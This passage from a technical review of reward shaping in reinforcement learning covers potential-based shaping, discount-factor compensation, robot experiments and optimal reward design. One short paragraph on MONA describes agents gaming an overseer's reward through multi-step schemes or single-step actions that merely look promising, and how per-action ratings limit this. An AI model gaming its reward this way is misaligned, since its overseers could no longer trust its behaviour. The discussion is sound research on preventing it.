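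Müller and Kudenko used small models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 48 to 75 per cent across seven tasks. Always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5 per cent. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time.

Even so, on all seven tasks the shaped agents learned faster than agents with only the sparse reward, though only slightly faster on the two where the answers were no better than chance. An earlier method adds the learned score directly to the reward, so a wrong answer can change which policy is best. It did about as well on two tasks but led to worse policies on three others.

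Müller and Kudenko isolated the effect of accuracy on a door-opening task by replacing the model with a labeller that made errors at a chosen rate. Learning became faster once at least 60 per cent of the labels were right. When every label was wrong, the agents started more slowly than unshaped ones but still learned the task. This tolerance of wrong labels depends on the agent also learning from the objective reward.

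### What is proved for tables and not for networks

The recomputed bonuses raise a problem that the theorem on changing potentials does not cover. Many learners store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Suppose γ is 0.9 and squares A and B had potentials of 0.2 and 0.4 when the agent moved between them, but those potentials have since risen to 0.5 and 0.7.

| Potentials used in the bonus | A to B | B to A |
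|---|---|---|
| Both old | 0.16 | −0.22 |
| Both new | 0.13 | −0.25 |
| New for arrival, old for departure | 0.43 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the agent earns a bonus in both directions, so it could collect bonuses by going back and forth. Bahrpeyma shows that this mixture breaks the telescoping sum. Recomputing both terms, as Müller and Kudenko do, gives ordinary potential-based shaping under the current potential. But the learner's problem changes slightly with each new potential, and recomputing both terms doesn't guarantee that the learner can cope with these changes.

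Bahrpeyma also separates potentials by what they depend on. If a potential changes only with time, the designer can treat time as part of the state, and the invariance theorem applies. A potential built from the agent's own Q-values or stored experience makes the reward depend on the learner's memory as well as on the environment. The bonuses still cancel along any one sequence of steps, but invariance in the original task no longer follows from the theorem. For tabular learning, Adamczyk and colleagues address this with their own convergence proof, which covers the narrow range of η.

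No such proof covers a neural network that learns from its own estimates and a replay buffer. Each change in the potential moves the target the network is trained to fit, and changing its estimate for one state can alter its estimates for others. The theorem establishes which policies are best in the shaped task, but not whether such a network will find one.

### The same optimal policy, but slower learning

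Even with tables and a fixed potential, a learner can be slow to find the optimal policy that shaping preserves. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the learner's first few updates. Suppose every Q-value starts at the same number, Q_init. After the agent first tries an action that doesn't end the episode, its estimate for that action rises only if

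r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q_init

Good shaping should raise the estimate for steps towards higher potential and lower it for all other steps. Whether it does depends on r and Q_init as well as the potential.

They demonstrate this on a 25 × 25 grid with V* as the potential. A learner that started with Q-values of 0 found a good route quickly, but learners that started at −1 or 1 had still not converged after 100,000 steps. When Q-values start at −1, even poor actions look better than expected, so the agent tends to repeat whichever it tried first. When they start at 1, every action looks worse than expected, and the agent has to try them all.

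Changing the initial Q-values would fix the problem, but this is hard to do in a neural network. Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state:

c = r/(1 − γ) − Q_init

where r is the reward for an ordinary step. The constant changes the bonus on each ordinary step by (γ − 1)c, which cancels the mismatch. In grid tasks with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, only the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

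The correction causes a problem where episodes end. With a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and Q_init = 0, the constant is −20, so any step that ends the episode earns a bonus of 20. Some learners then kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. The distance potential in the corridor failed for a similar reason.

The size of the objective reward also limits the size of the potential. With a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere and Q_init = 0, the potentials should lie between 0 and 1. If the last square before the goal had a potential of 10, the shaped reward for stepping into the goal would be 1 − 10 = −9, and the learner would at first avoid that step. The factor of 0.9 in the vision-language potential keeps the reward for that final step positive.

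Slow progress can also earn a negative bonus. When the potential is positive, this happens if the improvement in one step is smaller than Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.005, and a robot that acts many times a second could advance by less than that in one step. An exponential potential makes the threshold the same in every state but doesn't remove it.

### Navigation with a limited view

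Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava mazes were part of a larger experiment on whether shaping helps agents that see only their surroundings. They ran 160 training runs of 3 million steps each, all with the same learning algorithm and settings, and registered their main comparisons in advance. They tested lava and wall mazes, each with the 7 × 7 and the 5 × 5 view. The maze changed every episode and the agents had no memory, but the program that computed the potentials had the full map.

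The table gives the success rate averaged over the whole of training, with ten runs behind each number:

| Maze and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava mazes, the shortest-path potential beat both alternatives with either view, although its lead over no shaping with the larger view was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499). In 88 per cent of the episodes in which unshaped agents ran out of time, they had never got through the gap, where the shortest path leads.

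In the wall mazes, unshaped agents already learned well, so shaping had little room to help. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning (p = 0.002). The shortest-path average was even lower because three runs got stuck in loops. The other seven averaged about 0.93, and the difference from no shaping was not significant.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest a possible cause of the loops but did not test it. A shaped agent's value network has to predict the return minus the potential. The potential depends on the agent's position on the full map, which a small view often doesn't show. They found no evidence that shaping helps more when the view is smaller, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

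Neither potential made early training safer. With the 5 × 5 view, 19 per cent of the unshaped agents' episodes ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps, compared with 43 per cent with the shortest-path potential and 58 per cent with the straight-line one. Lowering the potential of squares next to the lava did not speed up learning for agents with the larger view.

### Shortest path or straight line

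A straight-line distance needs only the coordinates of the agent and the goal. A shortest-path distance needs a map and a search outwards from the goal, repeated whenever the map changes. The shortest-path distance worked better in the lava mazes, where the obstacle kept agents from learning, but not in the wall mazes. It therefore makes sense to train an agent without shaping first and see where it fails.

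A potential that accounts for obstacles matters even more for a planner with short lookahead than for a learner. Suppose the goal is behind a long wall and the potential uses straight-line distance. Once the planner reaches the point on its side of the wall closest to the goal, every plan shorter than the detour ends further away, so it stays there. A learner may eventually find the way round by chance, but the planner will repeat its decision indefinitely. With a shortest-path potential, some neighbouring square is always closer to the goal. The designer should keep the potential's values positive so that ending the episode early does not look attractive.

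A planner also needs the map for longer than a learner does, because it uses the potential at every decision. A learner needs the potential only during training, since the trained policy acts without the bonus. A designer who has no map can use the second model that Grześ and Kudenko built for R-max. The distances in that model ignore walls at first, then account for each wall once the agent runs into it.

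## Lowering the discount factor and paying for it in the reward

Potential-based shaping at an agent's own discount factor cannot change its optimal policy, so the agent with a discount factor of 0.5 still goes left in the corridor. A designer can change this agent's behaviour with a bonus that replaces the future value its low discount factor removes. From here on, γ is the discount factor the designer uses to judge behaviour, and γ′ is the lower one the agent uses.

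### Why a designer may prefer a low discount factor

Looking further ahead takes a planner more computing time, and it can also lower the reward the planner earns if its model is estimated from data rather than perfect. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains this as overfitting. The planner picks the policy that looks best in its estimated model. A longer horizon increases the number of policies that could look best, which makes it more likely that the planner picks one because of errors in the model.

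To measure this, they fix the reward, vary the transition probabilities and count the policies that are optimal in at least one case. At γ′ = 0, barring ties, the only such policy takes the largest immediate reward in every state. The count never falls as γ′ rises. For a task with 10 states and two actions, it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

If the data contain n samples of every action in every state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the planner's loss is at most

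R_max [1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ′)] + [2R_max/(1 − γ′)²] × √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies just described. The first part is the cost of short-sightedness and the second is the cost of a poor model. With γ = 0.99, lowering γ′ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first part from 0 to 90R_max, but it cuts the factor 2/(1 − γ′)² from 20,000 to 200. More data shrinks only the second part, so the best γ′ should rise with the amount of data.

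In experiments on 1,000 random tasks with 10 states each, evaluated at γ = 0.99, the best γ′ averaged less than 0.65 for data sets of 5 to 50 short trajectories. The same pattern appeared when the planner had a correct model but could only sample from it. On RockSample, an intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of sampled paths rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

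A designer can choose γ′ by cross-validation, which means fitting a model to part of the data, planning in it with several values of γ′, and scoring each policy in a second model fitted to the rest. In the reported tests, this method performed nearly as well as the best of three fixed values at every data size, although a model built from a small held-out set gives a biased estimate of a policy's value.

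Learners without a model benefit for a related reason. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that TD(0) with γ′ passes through exactly the same estimates as TD(0) with γ and an added penalty of

[(γ − γ′)/(2γ′)] × V(s)²

provided the second learner multiplies its rewards by γ/γ′ and its learning rate by γ′/γ. At γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.9, the weight of the penalty is 0.05. The penalty discourages large value estimates, which reduces the influence of noise. It applies once per visit, so it has little effect on states that the agent rarely sees. In small random grids, lowering the discount factor accordingly helped most when the data were scarce and covered the states evenly. It also helped more when the agent was slow to spread from its starting point to the rest of the grid.

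The loss from a short horizon also depends on how much the agent's actions affect which states come next. If they have no effect, the agent loses nothing by using γ′ = 0. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) include this effect in a bound like the one above. They also prove that actions cannot affect what a partially informed agent observes more than they affect the true states. They take this as a reason to consider shorter horizons when the agent cannot see the whole state.

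Many designers now choose the discount factor by a rule of thumb. *XQCfD* (2026) sets the effective horizon to a fifth of the episode's length and keeps γ between 0.95 and 0.995, so γ is 0.99 for a 500-step episode. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where agents learned to adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm, larger discount factors made long-horizon planning easier but learning less stable.

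An agent can keep a low discount factor and still plan far ahead if each decision lasts longer. An agent that repeats every action k times and discounts by γ′ per decision has a discount factor of γ′^(1/k) per step. With γ′ = 0.9 and k = 5, this is 0.979, which extends the effective horizon from 10 steps to 48. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) reports that combining action repetition with a low discount factor consistently did better than a high discount factor alone. However, the agent loses fine control because it cannot change its action within the k steps.

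### Moving the missing value into the reward

The other way is to change the reward. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, set γ′ = λγ, where λ lies between 0 and 1, and replace the reward r with

r + (γ − γ′)h(s′)

The heuristic h is a guess at V*. At λ = 1 the task is the original one. At λ = 0 the agent considers only its next reward, which accounts for later rewards only through h.

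If the guess is perfect, the exchange loses nothing. Putting h = V* into the Bellman equation, which defines the best value of a state through the values of the states that follow it, gives

max_a E[r + (γ − γ′)V*(s′) + γ′V*(s′)] = max_a E[r + γV*(s′)] = V*(s)

The two terms in γ′ cancel. V* is therefore also the optimal value function of the new task, and the same actions are optimal.

In the corridor, γ is 0.9 and the square to the right of the start has a V* of 0.729. The value of going right splits differently for each γ′, but its total does not change:

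| γ′ | Bonus for the first step right | Discounted value of what follows | Total for right | Total for left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.6561 | 0.6561 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2916 | 0.3645 | 0.6561 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.6561 | 0 | 0.6561 | 0.1 |

The agent with γ′ = 0.5 now goes right, and so does the one with γ′ = 0, which ignores everything after its next reward.

This bonus is closely related to shaping. If a designer uses the ordinary shaping bonus γh(s′) − h(s) but trains the agent with γ′, the reward is

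r + γh(s′) − h(s) = [r + (γ − γ′)h(s′)] + [γ′h(s′) − h(s)]

The first bracket is the exchange, and the second is potential-based shaping at the agent's own discount factor, which does not affect its preferences. The change in the agent's behaviour therefore comes from the mismatch between the two discount factors.

Cheng and colleagues add that the learning algorithm must train the agent to act well in every state it reaches, as Q-learning aims to do. With a very low γ′, the return from the starting state barely depends on later actions, so maximising only that return does not teach the agent what to do later. The agent also has to collect experience over full-length episodes, even though it discounts later rewards steeply.

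### What a wrong guess costs

In practice h is never exactly V*. Cheng and colleagues split the agent's loss, measured by the objective reward, into two parts:

V*(start) − V^π(start) = regret + bias

The regret comes from solving the new task imperfectly. It tends to be smaller when γ′ is low, because a task with a short horizon needs less data. The bias comes from solving the new task instead of the original one, and it disappears at λ = 1. Lowering λ increases bias to reduce regret, which is worthwhile only if h is good.

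If h is within ε of V* in every state, after adding whatever constant makes the fit best, then

bias ≤ [(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)²] × ε

This bound is very loose. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the factor is about 2,550. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.04. In the corridor, the rising potential is within 0.228 of V* when the best constant is added. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 0, the bound allows a loss of about 23, but the actual loss is zero because the agent still goes right.

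The constant makes no difference because only the comparison between states matters. This holds for tasks that never end. A task with endings can be treated as one of these if each ending counts as a state in which the agent stays forever, but the constant must then apply to the endings too. The distance potential in the corridor violates this condition, so an agent with γ′ = 0 goes left, just as the planner with H = 1 did.

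A finer analysis separates two kinds of error. The bias grows if h is too low along the best route, because the agent then sees too little reason to follow it. It also grows if h is too high in states that the agent visits. To rule out the second kind, Cheng and colleagues require h to be improvable, which means that in every state

max_a E[r + γh(s′)] ≥ h(s)

In words, the value that h assigns to a state must be no more than one step of planning can justify.

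If h is not improvable, the agent can fail to reach the goal. Suppose the agent in the corridor may stand still, and let h equal V* everywhere except on the last square before the goal, where it is 1.2 instead of 1. This h is not improvable because one step of planning from that square gives at most 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, which is less than 1.2. An agent with γ′ = 0 earns 1.08 for standing still there and only 1 for entering the goal, so it waits forever and its objective return is zero. An agent with γ′ = 0.5 enters the goal, because waiting earns 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 per step, for a discounted total of only 0.96. At lower discount factors, a smaller overestimate is enough to trap the agent.

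An improvable h never exceeds the optimal value of the new task. The value function of any real policy is improvable, and so are the estimates of some pessimistic algorithms, which learn from recorded data and assume low values for actions the data do not cover. Shortest-path planners typically need the opposite, an estimate that is never too pessimistic, so that they do not discard a good route. Grześ and Kudenko's version of shaping for R-max had the same requirement. Those algorithms go on to check their optimistic estimates, while an agent with a very low γ′ acts on such estimates directly.

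A heuristic h can be improvable without being useful, as a small test in the same paper shows. An agent starts on the third of ten states in a row, with γ = 0.9, and should always move right. With λ = 0.5 and h = 0, it is too short-sighted to do so. Cheng and colleagues then tried two other heuristics, both improvable: the value function of this short-sighted policy and that of a policy that moves at random. The random policy earns even less from the starting state, but its values rise and fall along the row much as V* does. At λ = 0.5, the agent found the optimal policy with the random policy's values but not with the short-sighted policy's. A designer should therefore judge a heuristic by how well it orders the states, since the return of the policy behind it can be a poor guide.

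### Tests on simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues tested the exchange on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs per method. They started with a low λ and raised it towards 1 as the agent gained experience, so that a poor heuristic would matter less over time. They trained the agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target and received −1 on every step until it did. The heuristic was mainly a multiple of the distance to the target. SAC struggled with both the original reward and potential-based shaping. Lowering the discount factor and compensating in the reward led to the best performance much faster.

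In the other four tasks, simulated bodies learned to move and received rewards at every step. The heuristic was a neural network trained on a batch of earlier trajectories to predict returns, and all agents that used it first learned to imitate the actions in that batch. Lowering the discount factor and adding the heuristic term to the reward sped up learning in every task, though only slightly in one, and may have led to a worse final policy in another. Lowering the discount factor in the same way with h = 0 gave no improvement over imitation followed by SAC, so the gain in these tests depended on the information in the heuristic.

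Ordinary shaping with the same heuristics did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues offer two explanations. First, shaping changes the scale of the rewards and values, to which algorithms such as SAC are very sensitive, whereas the exchange keeps values within their original range as long as h lies in that range. Second, shaping does not shorten the planning horizon, so the algorithm still has to estimate long-term consequences that the heuristic already covers.

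The main experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and each has some support. Müller and Kudenko's grid tests support the first, because they showed how much harm a mismatch between the potential and the initial Q-values can do. The hopping robot results support the second, because the best λ stayed near 0.95 throughout training and values above 0.98 slowed learning. At γ = 0.99, a λ of 0.95 would shorten the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 17. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the exchange, because Cheng and colleagues tuned two extra settings for it on each task.

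In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues also found that shaping sped up learning only marginally when the horizon stayed long. They trained a simulated humanoid to run, using a discount factor of 0.99. Potential-based bonuses were easier to tune than ordinary ones because their exact size mattered less. Training was far more stable when the bonus was Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with no discount factor. By the equation above, this adds 0.01Φ(s′) to standard potential-based shaping at 0.99, so it is a small version of the exchange.

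*Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (2023) applies the exchange to agents that learn only from recorded data. The designer computes h from the recorded returns, then changes the reward and discount factor of every stored step before training. The discount factor is lowered most in trajectories with high returns, where h is likely to be closest to the best achievable value.

### Discount zero on real robots

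The exchange is especially attractive for physical robots, because their data has to be collected in real time. In *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022) use it to train robots with γ′ = 0. Their heuristic comes from a control Lyapunov function, W, a tool from control theory that works like a measure of energy. W is zero at the target state. In every other state it is positive, and some available action lowers it. A controller that lowers W at every step will bring the system to the target, so it only needs to look one step ahead.

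The robot minimises costs, and the cost of each step is

ℓ(s, a) + W(s′) − W(s)

where ℓ is an ordinary cost for being away from the target and for using effort. This is the exchange with γ = 1 and h = −W, plus a shaping term that has no effect on the robot's preferences.

With the ordinary cost alone, they can guarantee that the optimal policy reaches the target only if γ′ is above 1 − 1/C, where C is the largest ratio, over all states, of the best achievable long-run cost from a state to the cost of one step there. If C is 10, γ′ must be above 0.9. With the new cost, the optimal policy reaches the target at any discount factor, including zero, provided every state has an action that lowers W by at least ℓ. The proof covers systems without randomness.

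They tested this on a four-legged robot whose existing controller did not keep to the requested speed. They built W from a much simplified model of the robot and trained a correction to the controller with γ′ = 0. Five minutes of walking reduced the speed error significantly. In a second test, the robot carried an extra load of a third of its mass, and one minute of data cut the tracking error to about a third.

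Their other test was a cart that had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. W is hard to construct by hand for this system, so they trained an agent in simulation with γ = 0.999 and used its value function instead. The simulated agent's policy failed on the real cart. They added a small correction to that policy and trained only the correction, with γ′ = 0. After one 10-second attempt, the cart could swing the pole up, though not smoothly and not from every starting position. After a second attempt, it did so reliably and recovered from pushes. The real data had to correct only the next step because the simulation had provided the long-term knowledge.

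This works only while the value function still fits the system. In further simulations, the method still worked when the cart's mass and friction tripled, but failed when the pole's length and mass halved.

A higher discount factor can compensate for a worse W, as a simpler pendulum shows. Westenbroek and colleagues designed W as if the motor could lift the pendulum straight up, then limited the motor's strength. With a strong motor, learning took 5 rounds of training with W and 92 without it. With a weak motor, which has to swing the pendulum back and forth first, learning took 198 rounds with W and 389 without it, and the agent needed a higher discount factor. In each case, learning took the least data with the smallest discount factor that worked.

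*Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2025) extends the idea from one step to H steps. The robot receives the usual shaping bonus, with the simulator's value function as the potential, and maximises the sum of its next H rewards. The value function then acts much like a leaf evaluation at the end of each H-step stretch. The robot uses the simulator to learn which states to aim for and real data to learn how to reach them.

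### Learning the reward from total returns

Without a simulator or recorded data, a designer has no h to start from. In *Reward Tweaking*, Chen Tessler and Shie Mannor instead learn the surrogate reward during training. They consider fixed-length tasks in which the designer judges the agent by its total undiscounted reward.

Every such task has a critical discount factor. At or above it, a policy that is optimal for the discounted reward is also optimal for the total reward. The critical value is about 0.56 in the corridor and about 0.72 in Samiei and colleagues' fork with rewards of 0, 50 and −50 on the right. Designers rarely know this value, and it may be higher than the learning algorithm can handle.

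Tessler and Mannor prove that for any γ′ above zero, some surrogate reward makes the discounted returns rank all trajectories in the same order as their true totals. The proof divides the reward at step t by γ′^t, which cancels the discount. With γ′ = 0.5, the reward at the corridor's goal would be 1/0.5⁴ = 16, which has a discounted value of 1 at the start. This is useless in practice because it restores the long-horizon problem that the low discount factor was meant to avoid, and after 1,000 steps at γ′ = 0.9 the multiplier has 46 digits. The proof also shows that the surrogate may need to depend on time as well as on the state.

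Their algorithm looks for a more convenient surrogate by comparing pairs of trajectories. It adds up the surrogate rewards along each one, discounted by γ′, to get G_i and G_j. The model's probability that trajectory i is the better one is

e^{G_i} / (e^{G_i} + e^{G_j})

The learning rule is the one Müller and Kudenko used for their potential, except that it uses the trajectories' true totals instead of the vision-language model's answers. As in inverse reinforcement learning, many different rewards fit equally well. The agent keeps training on the latest surrogate while its new trajectories provide further comparisons.

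In a small example grid world, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the wall on the right, except that a step inside a puddle in the middle gives −0.5. Below a critical discount factor of about 0.7, an agent with the original reward stays in the puddle and ends with a total of −11, while the best route earns −6.5. With a suitable surrogate reward, even an agent that looked only one step ahead would take the best route. This surrogate comes from a formula that requires the optimal values, so the example shows that such a reward exists but not that the algorithm would find it.

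The test of the learning algorithm was a simulated one-legged robot that hops for up to 1,000 steps. Tessler and Mannor trained five agents for each setting. The table gives the average total reward and the standard deviation across the five:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Original reward | Learned surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 ± 63 | 801 ± 510 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 ± 66 | 970 ± 253 |
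| 0.97 | 33 | 678 ± 6 | 2,266 ± 730 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 ± 654 | 2,996 ± 617 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 ± 369 | 3,097 ± 454 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 ± 246 | 3,405 ± 141 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 ± 106 | 3,161 ± 73 |
| 1 | no limit | 1,474 ± 608 | 1,331 ± 31 |

The surrogate helped most at discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, where the original reward left the agent too short-sighted. At 0.99, the best setting for the original reward, the gain was about 7 per cent, which is within the spread of five runs. As the discount factor fell from 0.99 to 0.97, the standard deviation of results with the surrogate rose from 141 to 730. The surrogate did not remove most of the loss from short-sightedness at 0.9 and 0.95, or fix the instability at 1.

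With the surrogate reward, agents at every discount factor below 0.99 averaged less than the 3,190 that agents with the original reward averaged at 0.99. The best single agents scored higher, reaching 3,622 at 0.985 and 3,572 at 0.98. A designer who can use 0.99 therefore gains little from the surrogate on this task, and learning it takes considerably more computation. The method is more useful when something else requires a lower discount factor. The surrogate's weakness at short horizons may come partly from being trained on stretches of at most 100 steps, which Tessler and Mannor did to save computation. It had to extrapolate to the rest of the episode.

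### Ranking whole trajectories and choosing single steps

Tessler and Mannor also prove that their ranking result fails at γ′ = 0. This seems to contradict the corridor example, where an agent with γ′ = 0 behaved perfectly once the designer had moved V* into the reward.

Their counterexample has three trajectories that start in state A. The first goes through B to C and earns 2 in total. The second goes through B to D and earns −1. The third goes straight to E and earns 1. A correct ranking puts the trajectory to E between the other two. But at γ′ = 0 only the first reward counts, and the trajectories to C and D begin with the same step into B. They always get the same score, so the trajectory to E can't rank between them.

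The agent can act well without this ranking. It only has to prefer B to E when it is in A, and C to D when it is in B. A surrogate reward that gives 2 for entering B, 1 for entering E, 2 for entering C and −1 for entering D produces both preferences. The agent then goes to B and on to C, and earns the full 2 under the original reward. Because it sees a new reward at each decision, no single number has to summarise the whole trajectory.

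When γ′ = 0, however, the surrogate must depend on where the action leads. If it depends only on the state the agent is leaving, every action gets the same reward and the agent has no basis for choosing. A second existence proof in the same paper has this limitation. Its bonus is the average V* of the states that would follow the optimal action, whichever action the agent takes. This bonus works for any γ′ above zero, because the agent then still compares the values of the next states, but it fails at zero.

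MONA meets this condition because the overseer rates each action. The rating takes the place of γh(s′), and the agent gains nothing from the early steps of a scheme to game the reward unless the overseer approves of them. The agent can still game the reward within a single step, for example with an action that merely looks promising, but Farquhar and colleagues consider that problem easier to address.

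## Searching directly for the reward a limited agent needs

Potentials and heuristics both start from a guess at V*. A designer without a good guess can instead test candidate rewards on the agent itself. This may not be worthwhile, since the designer could use the same computation to plan deeper.

### The optimal reward problem

The idea grew out of asking why animals find many things rewarding that produce no offspring directly, such as eating, playing and exploring, when evolution favours animals that leave more offspring. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat evolution as a designer searching for the reward that leads a learning animal to the highest fitness across the environments it might be born into. They define fitness with a function that scores the animal's whole life.

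For an engineer, the objective return takes the place of fitness. Let 𝓡 be the set of candidate rewards, G the agent, M the environment, and U_O(h) the objective return of a history h, which is everything that happens in one run. The optimal reward is

R* = argmax_{R ∈ 𝓡} E[U_O(h) | agent G maximises R in environment M]

The formula depends on both the agent and the environment, so two agents with different limits may need different rewards for the same task. If the objective reward is one of the candidates, the best candidate does at least as well as the objective reward. An agent without limits already earns the maximum with the objective reward, so no other reward can improve its performance.

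Singh and colleagues illustrate the evolutionary version with a 6 × 6 grid that holds two boxes. A closed box normally contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The search scored 54,000 rewards by the average number of meals agents ate. The best one gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having eaten, −0.01 for the moment after opening a box and −0.05 for every other hungry state. Opening a box was therefore slightly better than any other action, even when the box was empty. Agents with this reward practised opening the empty boxes and were ready when the food appeared, so they ate more over their lives than agents rewarded only for eating.

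The boxes were in different corners in different lives, and the candidate rewards could not depend on the agent's location. The search therefore picked out opening boxes, which was useful in every life, and each agent had to learn the route to them.

### A bonus for actions not taken recently

The clearest test with a short planning horizon uses the bird from the three-corridor grid. The bird can see the worm but may need to plan up to 8 steps ahead to eat it. When it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor.

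Sorg and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

R(s, a) = β_E × [1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0] + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in state s. The second term is 0 for an action it took one step ago, 0.5 for one it took two steps ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. With a positive β_c, a bird that cannot foresee a meal works its way through places it has not tried lately instead of choosing at random.

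They tuned the two weights separately for every lookahead depth from 0 to 9, then measured the objective reward over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials. The bonus made no difference at depth 0, where the planner considers no rewards and so acts randomly, or at depths 8 and 9, where its lookahead already reached every meal. It helped a great deal at depths 1 to 7. At some of these depths, the planner with the bonus did at least as well as a planner with the objective reward and two more steps of lookahead. With five actions, two more steps mean 25 times as many action sequences.

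The recency bonus contains no information about where the worm is. It improves the bird's search when all its plans score zero, whereas a potential based on V* would lead the bird straight to the worm. The bonus is therefore most useful to a designer who does not know V*.

In another version of the experiment, the same bonus also helped a bird that could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see the worm only when standing on it. The bird treated what it saw as the full state, so its model predicted food wherever it had found food before. Singh and colleagues report that over 10,000 steps the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms with the objective reward, 60.5 with random actions and 408.7 with the best mix of the two terms. In a longer test by Sorg and colleagues, the best mix earned about 65 per cent as much as an agent that kept track of which corridors it had already checked.

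Agents with other limits needed different rewards. Sorg and colleagues built a grid with a dark room two squares long, in which the bird could not tell the squares apart. With the objective reward, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. A penalty for entering places where the model had made errors led it to take the longer route around the room. This raised the objective reward per step from 0.014 to 0.090, almost as much as the best route that avoids the room yields.

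A reward tuned in this grid also worked in a second one, where a fan blew the bird off course in a way its model could not represent. With that reward, the bird earned 0.078 per step in the second grid, compared with 0.081 with a reward tuned there and 0.034 with the objective reward. The grids had different obstacles, but the bird had the same kind of faulty model in both, which supports the view that a good reward depends partly on the agent.

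### Why a general reward can do more than a potential

Shaping with a potential changes a plan's score only through the state in which the plan ends. Sorg and colleagues prove in their 2011 comparison that general rewards can express preferences that no potential can. The proof needs only two paths. Both start in s₁ and end in s₃ after the actions a₁ and a₂, but one passes through s₂ and the other through s₄. Neither earns any objective reward. With any potential Φ, both paths get the same shaped return:

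γ²Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₁)

With a general reward R, the returns are

R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γR(s₂, a₂, s₃) and R(s₁, a₁, s₄) + γR(s₄, a₂, s₃)

The designer can choose these four numbers freely, so the returns can differ. For example, a reward of −1 for entering s₄ makes the agent prefer the path through s₂.

An exact planner gains nothing from this freedom if the designer knows V*, because using V* as the leaf values already makes the planner's choices optimal. The freedom matters when the planner makes mistakes above the leaves.

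Sparse Sampling, a planner that examines only a few randomly drawn next states for each action, makes such mistakes. In the marble mazes, one move in five fails and slides sideways, with an equal chance of going to either side. If there is a pit on one side, a move has a 10 per cent chance of ending in it. A planner that draws two next states misses the pit 81 per cent of the time, and in most other cases it draws the pit once and treats the risk as 50 per cent. A general reward can penalise the move itself by a suitable amount, whichever next states the planner draws. A potential can only lower the value of the square the move normally leads to, which also penalises safe routes to that square.

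UCT has a different source of error. It simulates whole paths from the current state and scores each action by the average return of the paths that began with it. The first paths it simulates often include poor later actions, so a good first action can get a low score. The error shrinks as UCT simulates more paths, but a planner with little time has to act before then.

Sorg and colleagues compared general rewards with potentials in randomly generated mazes. With Sparse Sampling, general rewards led to nearly optimal behaviour at every depth from 1 to 4. Potentials did worse at every depth, whether they were tuned by search for objective reward or learned as estimates of V*.

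The UCT experiments used mazes in which moves never failed, so only search error remained. The planner simulated 100 paths per decision, at depths from 1 to 15. General rewards again came close to optimal behaviour at every depth, while potentials helped less at depth 15 than at depth 5. At depth 5, a potential tuned by search beat the exact V*, so the true value function is not necessarily the best potential for a planner that makes errors of its own.

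These mazes had only 25 squares, and the general reward was a table with an entry for every combination of state, action and next state. A table that large can encode a complete policy, so the planner has little to do. The results therefore show what a general reward can correct, but a large task would need a more compact reward.

### Policy Gradient for Reward Design

In the early experiments, researchers found rewards by testing thousands of candidates. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced this search with a method that improves the reward while the agent runs. They noticed that a fixed planner turns each reward into a policy, so the reward's parameters are also the policy's parameters. A designer can therefore tune them with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its return.

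The reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), where φ is a list of features, such as how recently the agent took an action, and θ is the list of weights. At each time step, the algorithm does the following:

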